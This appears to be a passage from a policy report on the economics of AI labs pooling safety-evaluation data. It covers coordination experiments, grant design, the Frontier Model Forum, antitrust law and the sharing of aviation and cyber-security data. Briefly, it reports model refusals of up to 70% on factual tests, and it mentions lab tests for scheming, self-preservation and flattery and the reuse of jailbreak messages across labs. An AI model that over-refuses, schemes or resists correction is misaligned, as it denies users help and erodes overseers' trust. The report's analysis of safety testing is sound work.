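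Closing the pool to non-contributors could bring δ down to zero, because a lab that kept its data would then get nothing from the others' contributions and have no reason to trick them into sharing. In theory, talking is fairly likely to help players coordinate when they have little reason to mislead one another. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2021) studies coordination games in which players have private preferences between the outcomes. In equilibria that further talks would not upset, the players always coordinate, and they choose the outcome they all prefer whenever there is one.

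### What people do in experiments

The best-known experiment on this problem is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990). They put 107 students into seven groups of 14 to 16. In each of ten rounds, every student chose a whole number from 1 to 7 and received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times the student's own number. Everyone would earn $1.30 a round if all chose 7, and 70 cents if all chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 would earn only 10 cents.

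Any outcome where everybody chooses the same number is an equilibrium. In the first round, 31% of the students chose 7 and 2% chose 1. By the tenth round, 72% chose 1, and the lowest number was 1 in every group. When students instead played repeatedly with the same partner, 12 of 14 pairs reached 7.

Large groups fare worse than pairs because they are more likely to include someone who starts with a low number. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of starting with a number below 4. The lowest number will then be below 4 in 19% of pairs but in 79% of groups of 15. The others respond by lowering their own numbers, and the group rarely recovers. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) analyses these experiments as a learning process in which players start out uncertain about what others will do and then become locked into an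 outcome. The global-games rule also predicts the collapse of the large groups. For pairs it predicts neither outcome, because with a 50% chance that the other player will match a higher number, the expected benefit of choosing it is 10 cents, the same as the cost.

Other experiments have tested whether supermodularity helps people reach an equilibrium at all. Yan Chen and Robert Gazzale, in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?* (2004), used a two-player scheme for correcting the harm that one player's actions cause another. Players had a new random partner in each of 60 rounds. The game was supermodular only when one parameter was at least 20. Play came much closer to equilibrium when the parameter was 18, 20 or 40 than when it was 0, and about as close at 18 as at 20. Mathevet (2010), in *Supermodular mechanism design*, also cites a comparison of five ways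 to fund a public good, in which people learned to play the equilibrium only under the supermodular ones.

These results support the theory that players learn to play an equilibrium, but not the hope that developers would build a large pool of shared data. Chen and Gazzale's game had only one equilibrium, so it could not show which of several equilibria people would choose. In Van Huyck and colleagues' game, people also learned to play an equilibrium, but the large groups learned to play the worst one.

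Jan Potters and Sigrid Suetens found a more encouraging result in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes* (2009). The same pairs of players played 30 rounds of games with a single, inefficient equilibrium. They cooperated significantly more when their choices were complements than when they were substitutes. A likely reason is that complementarity makes even a selfish partner respond to generosity by doing more. Complementarity may therefore help labs that interact repeatedly do better than the single-round equilibrium.

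### Communication and group size

*Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), by Russell Cooper and colleagues, reports an experiment in which communication greatly helped players coordinate. Two players each chose between a safe option worth 800 points and a risky one worth 1,000 points if both chose it and nothing otherwise. Without messages, no pair reached the efficient outcome in the later rounds. When one player could announce a choice beforehand, 53% of pairs reached it, and when both could, 91% did.

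In that game, a player who chooses the safe option gets 800 points whatever the other player does, so Aumann's objection does not apply. Two later studies tested games where it does apply. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), Gary Charness found that messages still worked well if players sent them before choosing an option. But in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001), Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton found that agreements were fragile when players cared which option the other chose.

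Larger groups can also succeed if they grow gradually. Roberto Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), started with pairs playing a game like that of Van Huyck and colleagues, then slowly added members who knew the group's history until there were 12. Some of these groups kept choosing high numbers, whereas groups that started large did not. Arno Riedl, Ingrid Rohde and Martin Strobel, in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (2016), let players choose whom to interact with. Players who chose high numbers shut out those who chose low ones, who then raised their numbers to get back in. Both medium-sized and large groups coordinated efficiently as a result.

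Leading AI developers resemble the successful groups in that they are few, can talk to one another, and expect to deal with one another for years. A pool could begin with two labs, add others, and exclude any that contribute nothing.

Other differences make success less likely. The students could see the lowest number after every round, but a lab cannot easily tell whether a rival has held back its most revealing test results. The students also knew the payoffs and did not compete for customers. Long relationships do not guarantee a good outcome either, because labs that expect their rivals to withhold data can keep withholding theirs indefinitely. The experiments therefore suggest that a small pool with clear rules could reach a good equilibrium, but not that developers will create such a pool without help.

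### Paying one lab more than another

A funder could try to remove the bad equilibrium with grants. In Example B, equal grants would have to exceed 3 each, or 9 in total.

Unequal grants cost less than half as much. Suppose the funder publicly promises Lab A slightly more than 3 for sharing, and Lab B slightly more than 1. Lab A will then share regardless of what the others do. Knowing this, Lab B expects to lose at most 1 by sharing, which its grant more than covers, so it will share too. Lab C gains 1 by sharing when both others share, so it needs at most a token grant. "All share" is then the only equilibrium, at a total cost of about 4.

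Identical labs receive different grants because each grant has to cover a different risk. Lab A's grant protects it against being the only lab to share. Once Lab A is certain to share, no other lab faces that risk, so paying Labs B and C to cover it would be wasteful. Dividing the same total of 4 equally would give each lab only 1.33, and "none share" would still be an equilibrium.

Ilya Segal studied such "divide and conquer" offers in *Coordination and Discrimination in Contracting with Externalities* (2003). In *Incentives and Discrimination* (2004), Eyal Winter analysed a team whose members' efforts determine the chance that a project succeeds. He proved that the cheapest rewards that reliably get everyone to work are different for every member, even if the members are identical, if and only if the project has increasing returns to effort. He also found that negligible differences between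 members can lead to large differences in their rewards.

The next table compares the options for Example B. The cheapest is a grant slightly above 1, which relies on the global-games prediction. If each lab treats 0, 1 and 2 other sharers as equally likely, it expects to lose 1 by sharing, and the grant more than covers that loss.

| Grants to Labs A, B and C | Total | What has to be true for it to work |
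|---|---|---|
| Just over 3 each | About 9 | Each lab follows its own interest |
| Just over 3, just over 1, a token sum | About 4 | Each lab also expects the others to follow theirs |
| Just over 1 each | About 3 | Labs choose as the theory of global games predicts |

The unequal grants leave Lab A with 8, Lab B with 6 and Lab C with 5, and competitors might object to a funder that favours one of them. The funder also has to know roughly how much each lab would lose by sharing alone. If it offers Lab A only 2.9, "none share" remains an equilibrium.

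Changing the order of decisions might achieve the same result more cheaply. Suppose the labs decide one after another, publicly and irrevocably. If Labs A and B have shared, Lab C will too. Lab B knows this, so once Lab A has shared, Lab B gets 5 by sharing and 2 by holding back. Lab A can expect 5 if it shares first and 0 if it does not, so it needs no grant. But if it is wrong about the others, it loses 3. A guarantee that compensated Lab A only in that case would cost the funder nothing if the others joined.

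Mathevet instead designs the rules of a scheme so that people learn to play its intended equilibrium. He adds payments that reward a player for a high report when others' reports are high and penalise a high report when others' are low. The payments must be strong enough to make the game supermodular. But stronger complementarity can also push the largest and smallest equilibria further apart, so he looks for the weakest payments that are sufficient. In some cases, this leaves only one equilibrium.

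Grants that move labs to a better equilibrium may not have to be permanent, unlike a subsidy that corrects underprovision. Once all three labs share, each would lose 1 by stopping, even without a grant. In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), Jordi Brandts and David Cooper tested temporary incentives on groups of four that had fallen into low effort in a game with the same weakest-link structure. A higher bonus for coordinating raised their effort, and a large increase worked no better than a small one. When the researchers later cut the bonus, groups that had reached high effort mostly stayed there.

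## What AI developers and other industries have done

AI developers already share some evaluation data with competitors, but only in small groups, and outsiders cannot see how much each company contributes. Cyber-security firms, airlines and makers of self-driving cars have been trying to share safety data for longer, with very different results.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic tests of 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 put their operator's instructions ahead of a user's, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts or schemed. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for problems such as flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Both companies published their findings, including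 unflattering ones. For example, the Claude models did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks and refused up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy.

The companies exchanged access and results more than data. Each ran its own tests, so neither had to give the other all its test items. They also tested only publicly available models, which limited what the results could reveal about unreleased work. OpenAI had launched a newer model, GPT-5, by the time it published its results.

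One of the tests offers rare evidence of how well attacks on one developer's models work on another's. OpenAI's red-teamers had found series of messages that led OpenAI's own models to break their instructions, and OpenAI sent the same messages to Claude. Both Claude models resisted them better than o3 did, which OpenAI had expected because the attacks were designed for its own models. Some attack data may therefore be less useful to a competitor than to the lab that produced it. But OpenAI reused the messages word for word, and a red team that adapted them to Claude might have had more success.

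The exchange also took place during a commercial dispute. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier in the month of publication. OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. Competitors can evidently cooperate on testing while guarding against business stealing. An exchange like this avoids the prisoner's dilemma because each lab can refuse to take part unless the other does. A permanent pool is harder because each lab must keep deciding how much to add.

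### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The nearest thing to a permanent pool is an agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. Six companies now voluntarily share information under it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers flaws in models (such as jailbreaks), threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons.

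Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, other vulnerabilities and safety protocols, according to its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says that this has led to concrete improvements at member companies. It has also used the exchanges to develop evaluation datasets on prompts that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. But the Forum is judging its own programme, and it has not published how much each member contributes or how much testing members would have done anyway. The full agreement is not public either, as a commenter on an online forum points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

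The published terms address business stealing by letting recipients use what they receive only for safety and security, such as improving safeguards or designing tests. This should make members more willing to share, as long as they trust one another to obey. But recipients may also generate training data to fix known safety gaps, and it would be hard to check that this training improved only safety. For example, the computer-use tasks that Kang and colleagues built could train a more capable agent as well as a safer one.

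The published terms do not tie a member's access to its contributions. If members can read everything regardless of what they upload, the arrangement works like an open pool among the six, and each has the usual incentive to let the others do the work.

Membership is also a poor guide to which developers need the data most. The six include Google, whose Gemini 3.1 Pro was cheap to break in FAR.AI's tests, but not SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest. The Forum intends to try sharing with other frontier AI companies, which could bring in developers with weaker safeguards.

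### A standards body and an accord

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had called in July for an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the planned body is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

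Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create an organization tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undecided. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They then decided to go ahead without it and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They do not appear to have announced a launch by early December.

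The planners also disagreed about whether the body should run tests itself. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account by 李, says that some of them wanted to add to the tests that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already runs. They did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models. A common test method is worth more when more labs use it, so if the body only sets standards, it will address the part of the problem where developers' choices most clearly reinforce one another. But it would not give any lab a new reason to share its results.

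Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company. As described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord does not require them to pool evaluation data. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the whole system. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulation.

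In December the White House set a deadline of 31 December for hiring the auditors, and dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Auditors could help a future pool even if they never share data themselves, because an auditor with access to both a lab's records and its uploads could check whether the lab had withheld its most revealing results.

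Some evaluation results already go to governments. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A government tester that finds a new kind of attack on one lab's model could tell other labs about it without revealing whose model it was. Labs would then benefit from one another's cooperation with the tester without dealing with one another directly.

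### What developers hold back, and why

Some secrecy protects tests, which lose their value once their questions enter training data. Gray Swan, for example, keeps test items private. Labs can avoid exposing questions by exchanging scores instead, as OpenAI and Anthropic largely did.

Labs also leave some safety research unpublished. The commenter on the Forum's agreement suggests that a lab's lawyers and press officers might approve sharing sensitive research with other labs but not publishing it, because sharing carries less risk of bad publicity. That argument applies to embarrassing findings, but not to findings that would reveal a lab's lead to its competitors.

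The Forum says that fears of competitive disadvantage, legal liability and penalties from regulators discourage companies from sharing. It warns that if sharing a finding also obliged a company to report it to the government, companies would "rationally limit what they share". A law meant to increase the information available could therefore reduce it. The Forum has an interest in light regulation, but the same concern shaped the older system for reporting aviation incidents.

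### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge most exchanges of information case by case, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

A working jailbreak reveals little about a competitor's prices or plans, so sharing one is unlikely to cause legal trouble. Test results for an unreleased model are more sensitive, because they may show how good the model is and when it will go on sale. An agreement to delay any model that fails a test goes further, because it restricts what the companies sell. Felstead discusses such restrictions on output separately from the exchange of sensitive information. Legal suspicion of coordination has some basis in theory, since joint decisions can reduce research in d'Aspremont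 and Jacquemin's model.

Rules that encourage contributions can create another legal problem. If the largest developers close their pool to non-contributors, they could shut out small competitors that have little to contribute. In September 2026, the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, made the broader accusation that the dominant American labs were forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Requiring less from small labs might reduce the risk of shutting them out, but it would also make it easier for them to free-ride.

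Clearer official guidance would be the simplest remedy. The US antitrust agencies published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. Felstead notes that Anthropic had asked that year for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law permits.

Felstead also suggests that Congress could copy existing laws on joint research and information sharing. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture are liable only for the actual damage they cause, instead of three times that amount. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes. Such protection can lapse, however, as it did for several weeks in autumn 2025 after Congress let the 2015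 act expire.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a similar exemption for AI companies. It would cover information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. By September 2026 the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). In the same article, OpenAI's policy chief says the company sees no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google.

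The Forum's members have been sharing information under ordinary antitrust law since 2025, so the law does not prevent them from pooling it, though it may limit what they can pool. If Congress passed the exemption and members shared no more than before, that would suggest competition is the larger obstacle.

### Cyber-security pools

American companies have exchanged warnings about cyber-attacks since the late 1990s, when the government encouraged each major industry to set up a centre for sharing them. Economists soon disagreed about how these centres would affect companies' own spending on security.

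In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn found that companies spend less on security when they share security information. As a simplified example, suppose each of two firms would buy 10 units of security on its own, and sharing lets half of what each firm buys also protect the other. Each can then buy 6⅔ units and still have 10 units of protection, so both save money without becoming safer. In the full model, protection can rise or fall. Each firm would also like to receive information without giving any, and unless firms have some incentive to share, the result is too little security.

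In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose found, by contrast, that sharing information and investing in security reinforce each other. The firms in their model compete on price for customers who value security, so better security brings in revenue as well as preventing losses. They also found that sharing is more valuable when the firms' products are more alike, whereas in Tsoy and Konstantinov's model similar products make firms less willing to exchange data.

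Both effects are plausible for AI developers, who could save on red-teaming but might also earn more from customers who value secure models. Either effect could be larger.

A data-sharing pool can depend on very few contributors. In 2018, the news site Nextgov reported that about 190 organisations outside the federal government had signed up to the US government's automated system for exchanging threat data, but only six were sending any back. This looks like free riding, although many members may have had nothing new to report. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of threat indicators shared through the system had fallen by 93% in two years, largely because one major source stopped contributing.

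VirusTotal, a website owned by Google, offers a clearer case of free riding. It checks suspicious files with many companies' antivirus scanners and shows the results. Some newer security companies were using those results without adding their own scanners. In May 2016, VirusTotal decided that only companies whose scanners were on the public site could receive other companies' results through its paid service.

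The Cyber Threat Alliance, which competing security companies founded in 2014, required members to contribute from the start. Under its early rules, each member had to supply at least 1,000 new malware samples a day that had not appeared on VirusTotal in the previous 48 hours. That condition stopped members from meeting the quota with files that everyone already had.

The alliance shows that direct competitors will pool raw material if each has to contribute and they can still compete on what they build from it. But a freshness rule would work less well for attacks on AI models, which are easy to reword.

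### Aviation and self-driving cars

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to collect accounts of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system has received about two million reports.

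A pilot gets this protection however many others report, so a pool can grow large without complementarity if each contributor benefits directly. The large number of reports is therefore not evidence that contributions reinforce one another. An equivalent for AI would be a promise from regulators not to penalise a lab for a flaw it reports promptly.

Since 2007, airlines themselves have also pooled flight-recorder data and staff reports through a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. More than 40 airlines take part, accounting for nearly all commercial airline flights in the United States. An airline can compare its record with the industry's but cannot look up a named competitor's. Airlines rarely advertise that they are safer than their competitors, and a crash can frighten passengers away from all of them. In the terms used earlier, business stealing is small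 and each airline gains a lot from its competitors' safety.

Makers of self-driving cars share much less. Hauke Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve employees at such companies for *My Precious Crash Data* (2025). The interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage that belonged to their company. Crash records are expensive to collect and prepare, and engineers use them to improve the cars. Some interviewees even found it hard to get data from other teams in their own company.

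Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes. It publishes the data, but companies can ask it to keep some details confidential, including the description of what happened. Reports can also be incomplete. In 2024, the self-driving company Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty because its first reports of a crash did not mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian. So even when reporting is compulsory, competitors may learn how many crashes happened but little about their causes.

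AI evaluation data resemble both kinds of record. An account of how a safeguard failed is like a pilot's report, since its main use is to prevent the same mistake. A set of graded hacking tasks is more like crash data, because a competitor can use it to build a better product.

### How to tell complements from substitutes

None of these histories measures how one company's contributions change another's. Vives and Vravosinos describe a test based on the covariance of players' choices, which is positive when the choices tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low.

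To illustrate the test, suppose a researcher observes many separate pools of two labs, where each lab decides for itself whether to share. The covariance is the proportion of pools in which both labs share, minus the proportion expected if their choices were unrelated. The figures in the table are invented.

| Situation | Chance that each lab shares | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| The same equilibrium in every pool | 50% and 50% | 0 |
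| Complements, with some pools stuck at low sharing | 90% and 90% in half the pools, 10% and 10% in the rest | +0.16 |
| Substitutes, with one lab doing most of the work | 90% and 10% in half the pools, 10% and 90% in the rest | −0.16 |
| No influence on each other, but a public scare affects half the pools | 90% and 90% in half the pools, 10% and 10% in the rest | +0.16 |

The middle two rows follow a result that Áureo de Paula and Xun Tang proved in 2012. If players' private reasons for acting are unrelated and the researcher compares games in the same circumstances, choices can be correlated only if different equilibria occur in different games. The sign of the covariance then shows whether the choices are complements or substitutes. A covariance of zero shows neither, because the same equilibrium may have occurred every time.

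A public scare can produce the same covariance as complementarity, as the last row shows. Public pressure may have had this effect in September 2026, when calls to slow AI development came shortly before both news of the planned standards body and the signing of the accord.

A few joint exercises cannot overcome these problems. The 2025 tests required both labs to agree, so a list of such exercises would leave out cases in which one lab was willing and the other refused. The Forum's agreement provides data on only one group of companies with one shared history. Even with ideal data, a researcher would need about 85 independent pairs of observations to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3.

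A change that affects only one lab would be more informative. Suppose Lab A loses half its red team to a company outside the pool and uploads less as a result. If Lab B then does more new testing, its work is a substitute for Lab A's, and if it does less, the two are complements. A researcher would have to measure Lab B's new testing separately from its uploads. The Forum could make such studies possible by recording when each member uploads data and how much new testing it does, and by letting an independent researcher see the records in confidence.
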